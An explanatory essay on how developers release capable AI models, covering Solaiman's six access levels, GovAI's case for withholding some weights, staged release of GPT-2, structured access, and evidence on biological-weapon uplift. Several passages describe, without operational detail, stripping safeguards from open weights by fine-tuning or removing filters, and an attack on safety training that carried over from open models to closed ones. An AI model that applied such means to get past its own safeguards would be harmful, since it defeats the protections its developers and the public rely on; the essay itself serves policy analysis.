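# Staged and partial openness: what Solaiman, GovAI and Carnegie propose for releasing capable AI models

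## Six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad body of data that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software. A company that has trained one has to decide who may use it and what they receive. It can keep the model in-house, sell access to it over the internet, or publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model on their own machines. Most of the options lie between fully closed and fully open, though people often describe the choice as one or the other.

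Three works map those options and propose how to use them. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the options on a scale of six levels of access. Irene Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Later that year, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. They argued that some near-future models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of publishing them. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) sought common ground between supporters and critics of openness. Seger and Solaiman are among the paper's 18 authors.

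### What a developer can release

Solaiman sorts the parts of an AI system into three groups. The first is the model itself, meaning the weights and whatever ability outsiders have to query, adapt or examine it. The second contains components for risk analysis: the training data, documentation of how the developer collected it, information about the workers who rated the model's answers, and the results of any evaluations. The third contains components for replication, such as the technical paper, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements logged during training. Developers hold back the risk-analysis material for reasons of intellectual property, consent or privacy. They hold back the replication material to protect themselves from competitors and because people can adapt it to harmful ends. The groups overlap, since reproducing a model exactly also requires its original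 training data, which Solaiman lists under risk analysis.

What a recipient can do with a model depends on which components they have. Seger and colleagues point out that weights are useless without the model's architecture, which is the code specifying its structure, and inference code, which runs it. A recipient with all three can use the model and, with very little computing, fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it does. Withholding the inference code does little to prevent this, since an outside programmer can write a substitute or ask a chatbot for one. A recipient who has the training code but no weights must pay for the training, which in 2023 cost between $10 million and $100 million in computing for a leading model.

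James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explains in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that without the training data, researchers cannot study how it shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the model represents different populations. They can only observe the finished system and guess. Landay calls publishing weights without the rest "open distribution". The usual term is "open-weight model", which means that anyone may download the weights, whether or not the data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, training data and documentation.

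### The six levels

Solaiman built her scale from releases that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and placed each system by how its developer first released it.

Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, was fully closed. Outsiders could read about it but not use it. The developer of a fully closed model keeps full control, and outsiders depend on what it chooses to show. Solaiman warns that companies can pick flattering samples. In the extreme case, only a small group knows that the model exists.

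The next level is gradual or staged release. The example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which the company released in 2019 in four sizes over nine months. Outsiders can do whatever the current stage permits, while the developer watches for misuse and studies possible harms between stages. This level fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a timetable, and each step in the timetable is itself one of the other levels. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 would now count as downloadable.

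With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a simple interface. Midjourney offers its image generator this way, through a website and the chat service Discord. Users type a request and receive a picture, but can do little else, which limits what researchers can learn. The company can filter requests or block a user at any time.

An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software send requests to the developer's servers. OpenAI first released GPT-3 this way. Outsiders can build products on the model and test it systematically, and some APIs also let them fine-tune it. The developer can still track users, cap the number of outputs and enforce its safety rules. But outsiders can sometimes work out details the developer keeps secret. They used a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes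 of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

At the downloadable level, recipients get the model's weights, as they did with Meta's OPT-175B. They can study the model far more thoroughly than through an API, and can also weaken or disable its safety controls. The developer may hold back the training data and attach a licence, but no one can recall the copies once they are downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper that still uses such a spectrum, lists what the developer of a closed model can do but the publisher of weights cannot: update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the system down.

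Fully open release adds all the other components. Solaiman's examples are GPT-J, from EleutherAI, and BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in the BigScience project. Outsiders can trace how such a model was made and try to rebuild it. The developer keeps no technical control. BLOOM's licence prohibits certain uses, but Solaiman considers such licences difficult to enforce when nobody can see what users are doing.

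Later authors have kept the scale and adjusted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, sets out seven levels:

| Solaiman's level and an example | Nearest level in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and an example |
|---|---|
| Fully closed: Gopher | Fully closed: Flamingo (Google) |
| Gradual or staged: GPT-2 | No separate level |
| Hosted: Midjourney | Hosted: Midjourney v7 |
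| API: GPT-3 | API to the model: Claude 4 (Anthropic); API with fine-tuning: GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable: OPT-175B | Open-weight: Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open: BLOOM | Weights, data and code with restrictions on use: BLOOM; the same without restrictions |

Staged release is no longer a separate level, which seems right. Listing fine-tuning separately is also useful, because a user who fine-tunes a model through an API can undo its safeguards even though the developer keeps the weights. BLOOM has moved down a level because of its licence, although its files have not changed.

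### Who gets access, and at what price

The scale describes what outsiders receive, and the developer decides separately who receives it. Solaiman calls a release gated when the developer selects its users, and notes that a developer can gate hosted access, an API or a download. Fully open release is the only level that by definition cannot be gated.

Gating is much stronger when a company hosts its model, because the company can withdraw a user's access. A company that sends out the weights has to trust every recipient not to pass the file to a colleague or share a login or a screen. Solaiman concludes that gating is unreliable as a technical barrier to downloads, but still thinks it is worth having because it makes sharing harder. Gating also has a political drawback, since whoever picks the recipients holds a good deal of power over who can study and profit from the model.

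Throughout her account of the scale, Solaiman is concerned that few organisations have the data, computing power and money to build large models. If they alone control access, they also decide how the models behave and whose values the models reflect. Most of them are in Western countries, but people use their products worldwide. Moving toward openness spreads some of this power and lets more people look for faults. Meta, for example, withdrew a public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation.

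Meta could take down the Galactica demo only because it was running the demo itself, a control developers lose as they open a model further. As a system becomes more open, audits and community research get easier, but the developer has fewer ways to stop deepfakes, disinformation and other misuse. Closing a model does not remove the danger, because, as Solaiman points out, some attacks require only the ability to send it queries.

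Solaiman's survey of releases shows that developers released models fairly openly until GPT-2 and restricted them more often afterwards. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) generally stayed near the open end, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. The most closed systems came from Google and DeepMind, and the most open from small organisations founded to be open. OpenAI usually chose something in the middle. Developers could have been more cautious about stronger models, or the pattern could reflect commercial interests, since the organisations able to afford large models were mostly companies with something to sell. Her charts are not enough to separate the two explanations.

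A model's size no longer indicates whether its developer will publish it. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 450 times Solaiman's six billion. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* describes a surge of openness in 2026, though the organisation campaigns for openness and may overstate the trend.

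Solaiman offers a framework for describing releases, but not a way to choose the right level of access. She names no capability at which a developer should withhold the weights, and she says no clear standard exists for when a system is safe to release broadly. She calls for safeguards at every level, outside expertise, and public money so that poorer research groups can take part.

### Dividing up the open end

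Solaiman's last two levels are both commonly called "open source". Seger and colleagues also use the term loosely, for any model whose architecture and trained weights are free for the public to download, regardless of its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's calling the model open source. Seger and colleagues think this distinction matters little for a study of risk, because licence breaches are hard to trace and licence terms will not deter someone planning serious harm.

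The GovAI report considers the downloadable level too coarse, because two developers can both publish weights and still enable different things, depending on what else they release. An appendix goes through the components one at a time. If a developer releases its optimised hyperparameters, the settings that govern how training runs, others can skip an expensive search and train a better model on the same budget. Snapshots of the weights from earlier in training let people run or fine-tune partly trained versions. Data-processing code lets them reproduce the pipeline that prepared the model's data, and safety code shows how the developer tried to prevent misuse. The appendix also lists tacit knowledge, the engineers' know-how that no download contains.

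In the report's fourth recommendation, Seger and colleagues therefore call for developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on fine-grained standards for when to release which components, based on the risks of each combination. A single rule for everything called "open source" could burden harmless releases or let dangerous ones through. They present the appendix as a start on a much larger project in which open-source communities should play a central part.

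Some of that work now exists. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* summarises a framework that researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026. The framework separates data, code, weights, documentation and governance, and also covers the safeguards and infrastructure around a model. It supplies vocabulary for describing openness but, like Solaiman's work, doesn't include the standards GovAI had asked for on when to release a component. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*, by one of the co-authors, explains that the group deliberately prescribed no correct level of openness.

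Models described as "open" still differ widely in what their developers disclose. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosing how developers had trained them. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.2 criteria on average, and none gave access to training code or to data that outsiders could replicate. All 14 entries in the more open group gave access to both, and they averaged 16.1. Part of this gap comes from the method, because access to code and data also determined each entry's group. The variation within the groups is more informative. Of the open-weight entries, 23 stated the size of the training data, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it. Even in the more open group, no entry met the criterion for reporting which languages the data contained.

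### Available is not the same as accessible

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) revise Solaiman's 2023 scale, arguing that it describes only availability, meaning whether a developer has released a component and to whom. They add accessibility, which is whether people can actually use the component, and divide it into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and running costs. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs and the skill a user needs. Utility is whether the system does what a given group wants, such as working well in their language.

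Their comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4 shows the difference. Llama's weights are free to download, but the hardware needed to run the model is expensive. It has 405 billion parameters, each taking up two bytes at the original precision, so loading it requires 810 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre processor at the time, has 80 gigabytes. Holding the model takes eleven of them, and processing the longest inputs it accepts takes a twelfth. At about $25,000 each, twelve cost $300,000, before servers and electricity. Storing the parameters at lower precision reduces the minimum to eight processors and $200,000. Full fine-tuning takes about four times as much memory as loading the model.

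Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-4, but for most people it was far easier to use than the open model. Anyone with an account could use it through a web page, or through the API for $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The price of twelve processors would have bought ten billion output tokens.

Users of Llama 3.1 don't necessarily need their own hardware. Other companies host the model and, according to the same source, sell access for $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens. But a hosting company can monitor its customers much as OpenAI can, so those who want to protect confidential data or avoid being watched still have to pay for the hardware to run a large model privately.

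Accessibility also complicates the trade-off between openness and misuse. In a talk on *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman recalled that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan. She attributed this to the simple interface, which someone without technical training could use, rather than to the underlying model. A closed model with a simple interface may therefore reach more ill-intentioned people than an open model that needs many processors to run, although the closed model's developer has the means to notice and block them.

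Hardware is still a barrier to running the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte. For its predecessor Kimi K3, which is the same size, the chip maker AMD describes a setup of eight data-centre processors with 288 gibibytes of memory each. But hardware limits the use of only the largest models, and after a release other people can lower the requirements without asking the developer. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Smaller models trained to imitate it perform fairly well, and one with eight billion parameters runs on a personal computer.

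## GovAI's case for withholding the weights of some models

Seger and colleagues address when a developer should withhold a model's weights, which Solaiman's scale does not cover. Their central claim is that publishing the weights of certain highly capable models will be too dangerous, "at least initially". They define a highly capable model as a foundation model that performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. Its weights may become safe to publish later, as society grows more resilient and safety techniques improve. Until then, if a developer finds that a model poses significant threats and that the benefits of publishing the weights do not outweigh them, the developer should by default release the model some other way.

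GovAI is concerned with extreme harms. As a guide, it cites a definition that starts at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The abilities that could lead to such harms include material help with biological or chemical weapons, successful cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and highly effective manipulation. GovAI does not say how well a model would have to perform at any of these before its developer should withhold the weights.

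In a footnote, Seger and colleagues say that they do not consider the models of 2023 too risky and make no prediction about the next generation. Yet earlier in the report they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. This planning assumption is easy to mistake for a forecast, and some readers did so.

Another footnote explains why the paper refers to "highly capable" models rather than "frontier" ones. A model keeps its abilities when the frontier moves past it. If it can help someone attack a power grid, it can still do so after a rival has built a better model, so falling behind the frontier is no reason to publish it, though better defences might be. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model for high-volume work, is a recent example. Anthropic (2026) says the model is not at the frontier, but still treats it as able to help people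 with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and runs filters to block such requests. Carnegie addresses the separate problem of marginal risk, which is whether withholding a model still achieves anything once others have published its equal.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

The argument starts from the fact that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company that hosts its model can later loosen safeguards that prove too strict or cut off users who misuse it, but a company that has published the weights can do neither. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A month later the company said it had cut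 off scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some filters are separate code that checks a model's inputs or outputs, and anyone running their own copy can leave them out. The image generator Stable Diffusion had such a filter, but it was so easy to disable that the developer, Stability AI, removed inappropriate material from the training data for later versions. Seger and colleagues conclude that if users can easily remove a safeguard, it is often better for the model not to have the dangerous ability at all. Published weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers used two open models to develop a method of overriding safety training, and found that it also worked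 on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model to restore an ability that the developer trained out, or to add one it never had. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that adding an ability is harder than removing a filter, because it requires suitable data, computing power and skill. Companies that offer fine-tuning through an API can inspect the data that customers send, but nobody inspects fine-tuning done on a private machine. A developer's safety tests therefore apply only to the model as released, and other people may run a very different version.

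The last step in the argument is that users may not install safety updates. Many never update even ordinary software, although patches protect them and often make the program work better. A safety update to a model often limits what users can do with it, so someone making nude art with an image generator or planning a crime has a reason to keep the old version.

### Attackers, defenders and the price of a model

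Very few people could build a leading model, but many could afford to run one. Seger and colleagues estimated the costs for Llama 2 70B, the largest version of the model Meta released in July 2023. Training took about 1.72 million processor-hours, which at $1 to $2 an hour comes to between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Running the finished model required two rented processors, at about $4 an hour for the pair. Even the lower training estimate would pay for 48 years of continuous use. An attacker may need only a few good answers, such as one that reveals a critical weakness in infrastructure.

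But training costs fall over time. The report also cites estimates that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that an equally powerful model would have cost $450,000 by September 2022. If those estimates are right, withholding a model's weights delays determined attackers but doesn't stop them permanently, which fits the words "at least initially".

Publishing also helps defenders, and in ordinary software they usually gain more from it than attackers do. To assess whether this holds for AI, Seger and colleagues use five factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's study of how publishing research affects the offence-defence balance. When a bug in a widely used program is disclosed, attackers learn little because they would probably have found it anyway, a factor called counterfactual possession. Defenders have ample resources for finding a solution, because many programmers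 can look at the code. An effective solution is usually available, since a patch can close the hole completely, and it is easy to spread because most programs update themselves.

A flaw in a large AI model is different. Most attackers could not have obtained the model if it had not been published. They are also becoming more able to use published models, as more people learn to fine-tune them and guides appear online. Outside researchers who want to help often lack the computing power to run the largest models. Their fixes are seldom complete, because nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to trace every fault to its source, and because some kinds of misuse call for changes in society more than in code. Nobody can make users of a published model install a fix.

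Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. The balance between offence and defence will vary with the model, the use and the components released, and new defences may change it. They still hold that publishing AI leans further towards offence than publishing software does. Software publishing favours defence by a good margin, so publishing AI could still favour defence overall. But the comparison weakens the popular argument that open models must be safe in the long run because open software has been.

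### What openness does well

The GovAI report weighs these risks against three benefits. One is that outsiders can evaluate the model. For simple bugs, Seger and colleagues think a company can get much of this benefit by paying people to report them. Openness matters more for complicated safety problems, such as abilities nobody knew a model had, which people sometimes discover only after months of use or after fine-tuning. Investigating these problems requires changing the model and seeing what happens, which APIs often restrict. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need nearly full access, although Seger and colleagues judged in 2023 that the methods for this research were too immature for the largest models.

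The second benefit is progress, which the report divides by kind. Openness helps most with new applications, because a developer with the weights and documentation can adapt a model to a particular job and test it inside the finished product. It also helps safety research, though less than it might, again because outsiders lack computing power. It helps least with advancing the frontier, which takes money, data and staff that few organisations have. Seger and colleagues are also unsure whether faster progress at the frontier is a benefit, since the dangers may grow with it.

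The third is spreading control over AI. GovAI distinguishes between who builds AI, who uses it, who profits from it and who governs it. It finds the case for openness strongest on building, because open models let large communities examine and change a system and learn how to make the next one. It concedes very little on governing, because a company that publishes a model has still made a decision affecting everyone without consulting them. The company may even gain influence, since it can build other people's improvements into its own products and hire from a community that already knows its tools.

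GovAI argues that less risky methods, such as staged release and special access for researchers, can provide many of the benefits of open weights, though it admits that they will not replace all of them. It expected a shortage of computing power to keep the open-source community well behind, but companies with large budgets, including Moonshot AI, have since published their best models. People who want open weights therefore no longer depend on what small groups can afford to train. This makes openness a stronger check on the leading companies than the report allowed, but it also puts more capable weights into circulation.

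### Risk assessments and the role of governments

The report's second recommendation is that developers use rigorous risk assessments to identify which models are too dangerous to publish. These assessments should be more thorough before publishing weights than before opening an API, because developers can't undo publication. Assessors should consider how users could change the model as well as how it behaves now, which means finding out how easily its safeguards could be removed and letting the testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour fine-tune it. They should also consider how the model would work alongside other tools and institutions. Seger and colleagues suggest borrowing from the nuclear industry, which combines estimates of how likely an accident is with checks that a plant could withstand particular failures.

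GovAI doubts that companies will do all this unprompted. A developer might do a superficial assessment, choose a friendly assessor, or ignore an unwelcome result. GovAI's fifth recommendation is therefore that governments oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough. Governments could make developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen or avoided, which would reward those who test carefully and keep some ability to limit damage after release. They could also pass regulations that require risk assessments, reports of dangerous abilities and access for official auditors, and that set conditions for publishing weights. They could enforce these rules through licences beforehand and fines afterwards.

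Liability is lighter and more flexible than regulation, but it is hard to apply when a criminal uses the model to cause harm. It also takes effect only after the damage is done, which is a serious weakness if the main worry is an irreversible mistake. Only regulation can stop a release in advance, but it costs more to comply with, and the companies it covers may end up shaping it. Seger and colleagues recognise that businesses could use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors, and they leave the right mix of policies open.

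### Testing the premise on biological weapons

Whether these measures are needed depends on how dangerous models are. The report's most prominent example is biological weapons, and its best-known evidence is a forecast by Anthropic. In 2023 the company had biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours probing its models. It concluded that models without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone. The effect was probably small, but Anthropic thought the risk could become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more".

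In *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked all the report's citations on biological risk that they could find and thought none of them good evidence. 1a3orn argued that a model adds to the danger only if it supplies information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and only if lack of information is what holds attackers back. If the main obstacle is producing the material, better instructions change little. In one citation, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 could re-engineer certain harmful compounds, but details of those compounds were already online. Another relied on an experiment that had no comparison group using ordinary search. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of the evidence, but Anthropic had published its conclusion without the supporting data.

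Some of the people 1a3orn was criticising largely agreed. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a co-author of the GovAI report accepted the criticisms of the literature it cited and of how strongly it had put its case. Other readers objected that 1a3orn had described the report as a call to ban powerful open models, when it had expressly declined to call existing models too risky. 1a3orn accepted that they should have distinguished more carefully between present and future models, but replied that the report made claims about models of some indefinite future while recommending policies for now. The recommendation to assess models before publishing them still holds without those citations, since the purpose of an assessment is to find out whether a model is dangerous. But the suggestion that danger was near rested on very little that outsiders could check.

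Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) later provided better evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, running the kind of controlled comparison that 1a3orn had found missing. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through harmless tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The filters for dangerous requests were switched off, which made the models closer to what someone with open weights would have.

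Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further before giving up. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be because people learn hands-on laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. The models also frequently suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, though later models may not.

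So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic's own assessments suggest the opposite. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model had reached its third AI safety level, and released it with the matching protections. Seger and colleagues had named models of that level as their main concern. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with inventing new ones. Expert testers found it weak at generating original ideas and prone to scientific errors that users without expertise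 in the area did not notice.

The two results are compatible because the trial and the card answer different questions. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners accomplished in hands-on work, using models that were more than a year old when Opus 5.5 appeared. Anthropic judged what a newer model might do for someone with basic technical training, based on tests of the model and the opinions of experts who had probed it. The standards of proof also differ. Researchers running a trial presume that AI has no effect until the data show one, whereas Anthropic, for its safeguards, assumes that a model is dangerous if it seems about as capable as earlier models it had already decided to treat as dangerous. Anthropic describes this treatment as conservative, and in its entry for Claude Fable 5.1 it says that it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold.

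The 2023 forecast was therefore right about when Anthropic would begin to treat its models as dangerous, though no public experiment has shown that they are. A company that sells access to closed models benefits somewhat if people believe open ones are risky, but complaints about Fable 5's filters suggest that the company's caution also drives customers away.

The remaining uncertainty matters more when the possible harm is larger. The LessWrong post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* roughly estimates that open models that significantly help amateurs would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, mostly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The post calls this figure quite uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. But if such a pandemic kills 30 million people, each additional tenth of a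 percentage point in its yearly probability adds 30,000 expected deaths a year. A laboratory trial with 153 participants could not detect a change that small, so the lack of a significant result is weak grounds for publishing a model that experts believe could help amateurs.

Withholding weights would also leave some dangerous tools in circulation. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the GovAI report, says he expects scientists to put their questions to AI agents, which will then operate specialised biology software for them. Most of that software is already open-source and has no guardrails. A developer deciding whether to publish a general model would therefore have to test the model together with the software.

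## Staged release, restricted downloads and other alternatives to publishing weights

People who recommend staged release use the term for different things. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, publishing the weights of a larger model at each step. Seger and colleagues also propose releasing successively larger versions, but with each one kept behind an API. In other cases the model stays the same and access to it widens, as when Stability AI hosted Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights. Solaiman counts both GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion as staged releases. Whether a stage includes publishing weights matters most when that stage goes badly, because a developer can withdraw a model from an API, but after publishing weights it can only cancel the next step.

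### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company's report on the release, explains the reasoning. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so what OpenAI learned from a small one could guide its decision on the next. The delay also gave other people time to prepare.

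Four universities and research centres studied the larger versions before the public had them. They either signed a legal agreement to receive the model or used it through a secure interface. The agreement barred them from passing the model on or using it commercially. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

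Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In the first study, they picked the most readable samples by hand, and readers rated those from the two largest models about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. A second study used an automated process and many more samples, which was closer to how a spammer would work. OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

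The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, anarchist and jihadist texts and found that it could then produce propaganda consistent with each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to have little technical skill, and it found nobody sharing working tools. It acknowledged that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

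OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but neither stopped the final release. By then, withholding the model would have achieved little, because others could build their own. Two students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, and a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger language models had already been released, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged the release of its own model, Grover, praised OpenAI's intention in MIT Technology Review but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

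GPT-2's staged release shows that a developer can organise useful research between steps. It is poor evidence that staging prevents harm, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published all four models in February 2019. Withholding larger models is also a crude way to hold back a dangerous ability. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses.

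### Staging as a test

Seger and colleagues propose using the stages to decide whether to publish the weights. The developer releases one version behind an API, watches how people use and misuse it, studies its effects on society and adds any protections needed. It then releases a more powerful version only if that seems safe. Having to add many safeguards along the way is a strong sign that publishing the weights would lead to malicious use, because anyone with the weights could get around safeguards that may be adequate for a hosted model.

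A clean record is weaker evidence, because people using an API cannot alter the model as freely as people who have the weights. Someone planning serious harm may also avoid a service that keeps records. Seger and colleagues therefore treat the test as one part of a wider risk assessment, and a good result supports publishing only if the rest of the assessment finds no significant problem.

Staged release delays the developer, and competitors can take its customers in the meantime. Seger and colleagues suggest that regulation could prevent this by requiring the whole industry to follow the same process. Users also have to wait longer for the model's benefits. Solaiman notes that there is no standard interval between stages and that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

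### Lending the tool and keeping the file

GovAI's third recommendation is that developers work out why they want to publish a model's weights, then look for a less risky way to achieve the same thing. Many of the alternatives rest on Shevlane's idea of structured access, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a file they could copy. Similarly, laboratories that print DNA to order supply useful sequences but have to screen orders for anything that could go into a weapon.

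Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version. Leaving part of a system out of a public release is a poor substitute for these controls. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The chatbot could not reply without that code, but users who found a replacement online had the complete system.

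A hosted service lets a developer distinguish more finely between uses. OpenAI let GPT-3 customers extract keywords from documents, prohibited spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts. A developer that doesn't want its model making medical diagnoses can turn away customers who plan to use it that way, without having to remove medicine from the training data. Shevlane also reviews ways of protecting a copy on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone changes them. He considers this difficult and worth attempting mainly for products such as self-driving cars that cannot rely on an internet connection.

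Ordinary APIs are often too restrictive for safety research, so Seger and colleagues support research APIs, which would give approved scientists more freedom to fine-tune and examine a model. These could provide much of what safety researchers gain from open weights, but researchers would still depend on the developer to tell them what they were studying. One team comparing language models left out OpenAI's InstructGPT because it could not establish how that model differed from GPT-3. Studying a model's internal mechanisms remotely is even harder. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send an analysis program to the developer, who would run it and return the results. This would suit a planned experiment better than open-ended exploration.

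Some work requires the weights themselves. In a gated download, the developer sends them only to chosen recipients, who can then modify the model and test it inside a finished product. Seger and colleagues want developers to check each recipient's plans, past activities and funding, and to keep records. They also want developers to put a unique fingerprint in each copy of the weights where possible. A fingerprint may reveal whose copy leaked, but the developer cannot undo the leak. Gated download gives recipients nearly all the technical benefits of open weights, but it excludes contributions from people the developer has never heard of, which are a large part of the reason for publishing anything openly.

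GovAI recommends using outside auditors to check a model's safety. The Alignment Research Center, for example, looked for dangerous abilities in GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Auditors can find problems before the public is exposed to them, and can do a good deal of this work just by querying the model. But there are few auditors, and developers set the terms of their work. Seger and colleagues therefore want auditors' reports to go to the public or a government overseer, and want governments to consider requiring audits of large and potentially dangerous models.

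Safety bounties recover some of the public scrutiny that published weights would allow, by paying people who find and report dangerous behaviour. When OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, it offered API prizes worth $20,000 in total and received more than 1,500 submissions. These seemed to contain few problems that its own testers had missed, but the company learned which attacks people tried most often. Bounty hunters usually work through an API, and Seger and colleagues are unsure how much this limits what the hunters can discover. They suggest vetting the most successful hunters and giving them deeper access to the model.

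None of these methods gives the public a say in how a company runs its models. For that, GovAI suggests citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, oversight boards with public representatives, and government regulation. Shevlane argues that publishing weights doesn't solve this problem either, because it lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no power over what anyone else does with it.

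### Leaks and favourites

Stability AI planned to host Stable Diffusion at first, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and about a week later they were on the open internet. Seger and colleagues expect such leaks to be frequent because the files are fairly small, usually under 256 gigabytes in 2023, and people can pass them on without a trace. The largest models now fill more than a terabyte, which slows copying but does not prevent it.

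The leaks weaken the case for gated download more than the case for APIs, since only gated download depends on every recipient to keep the weights private. Solaiman and colleagues had already recognized in their work on GPT-2 that each additional partner improved the research but raised the risk of a leak. GovAI advises giving weights only to researchers whose work requires them.

Choosing who gets access is also difficult, because a company with more requests than it can handle may favour people it already knows, or those whose work helps it sell the product. Even the researchers it approves may have what Seger and colleagues call "independence by permissions". They can report whatever they find, but the developer decides what they can look for, and they may not know which permissions to request.

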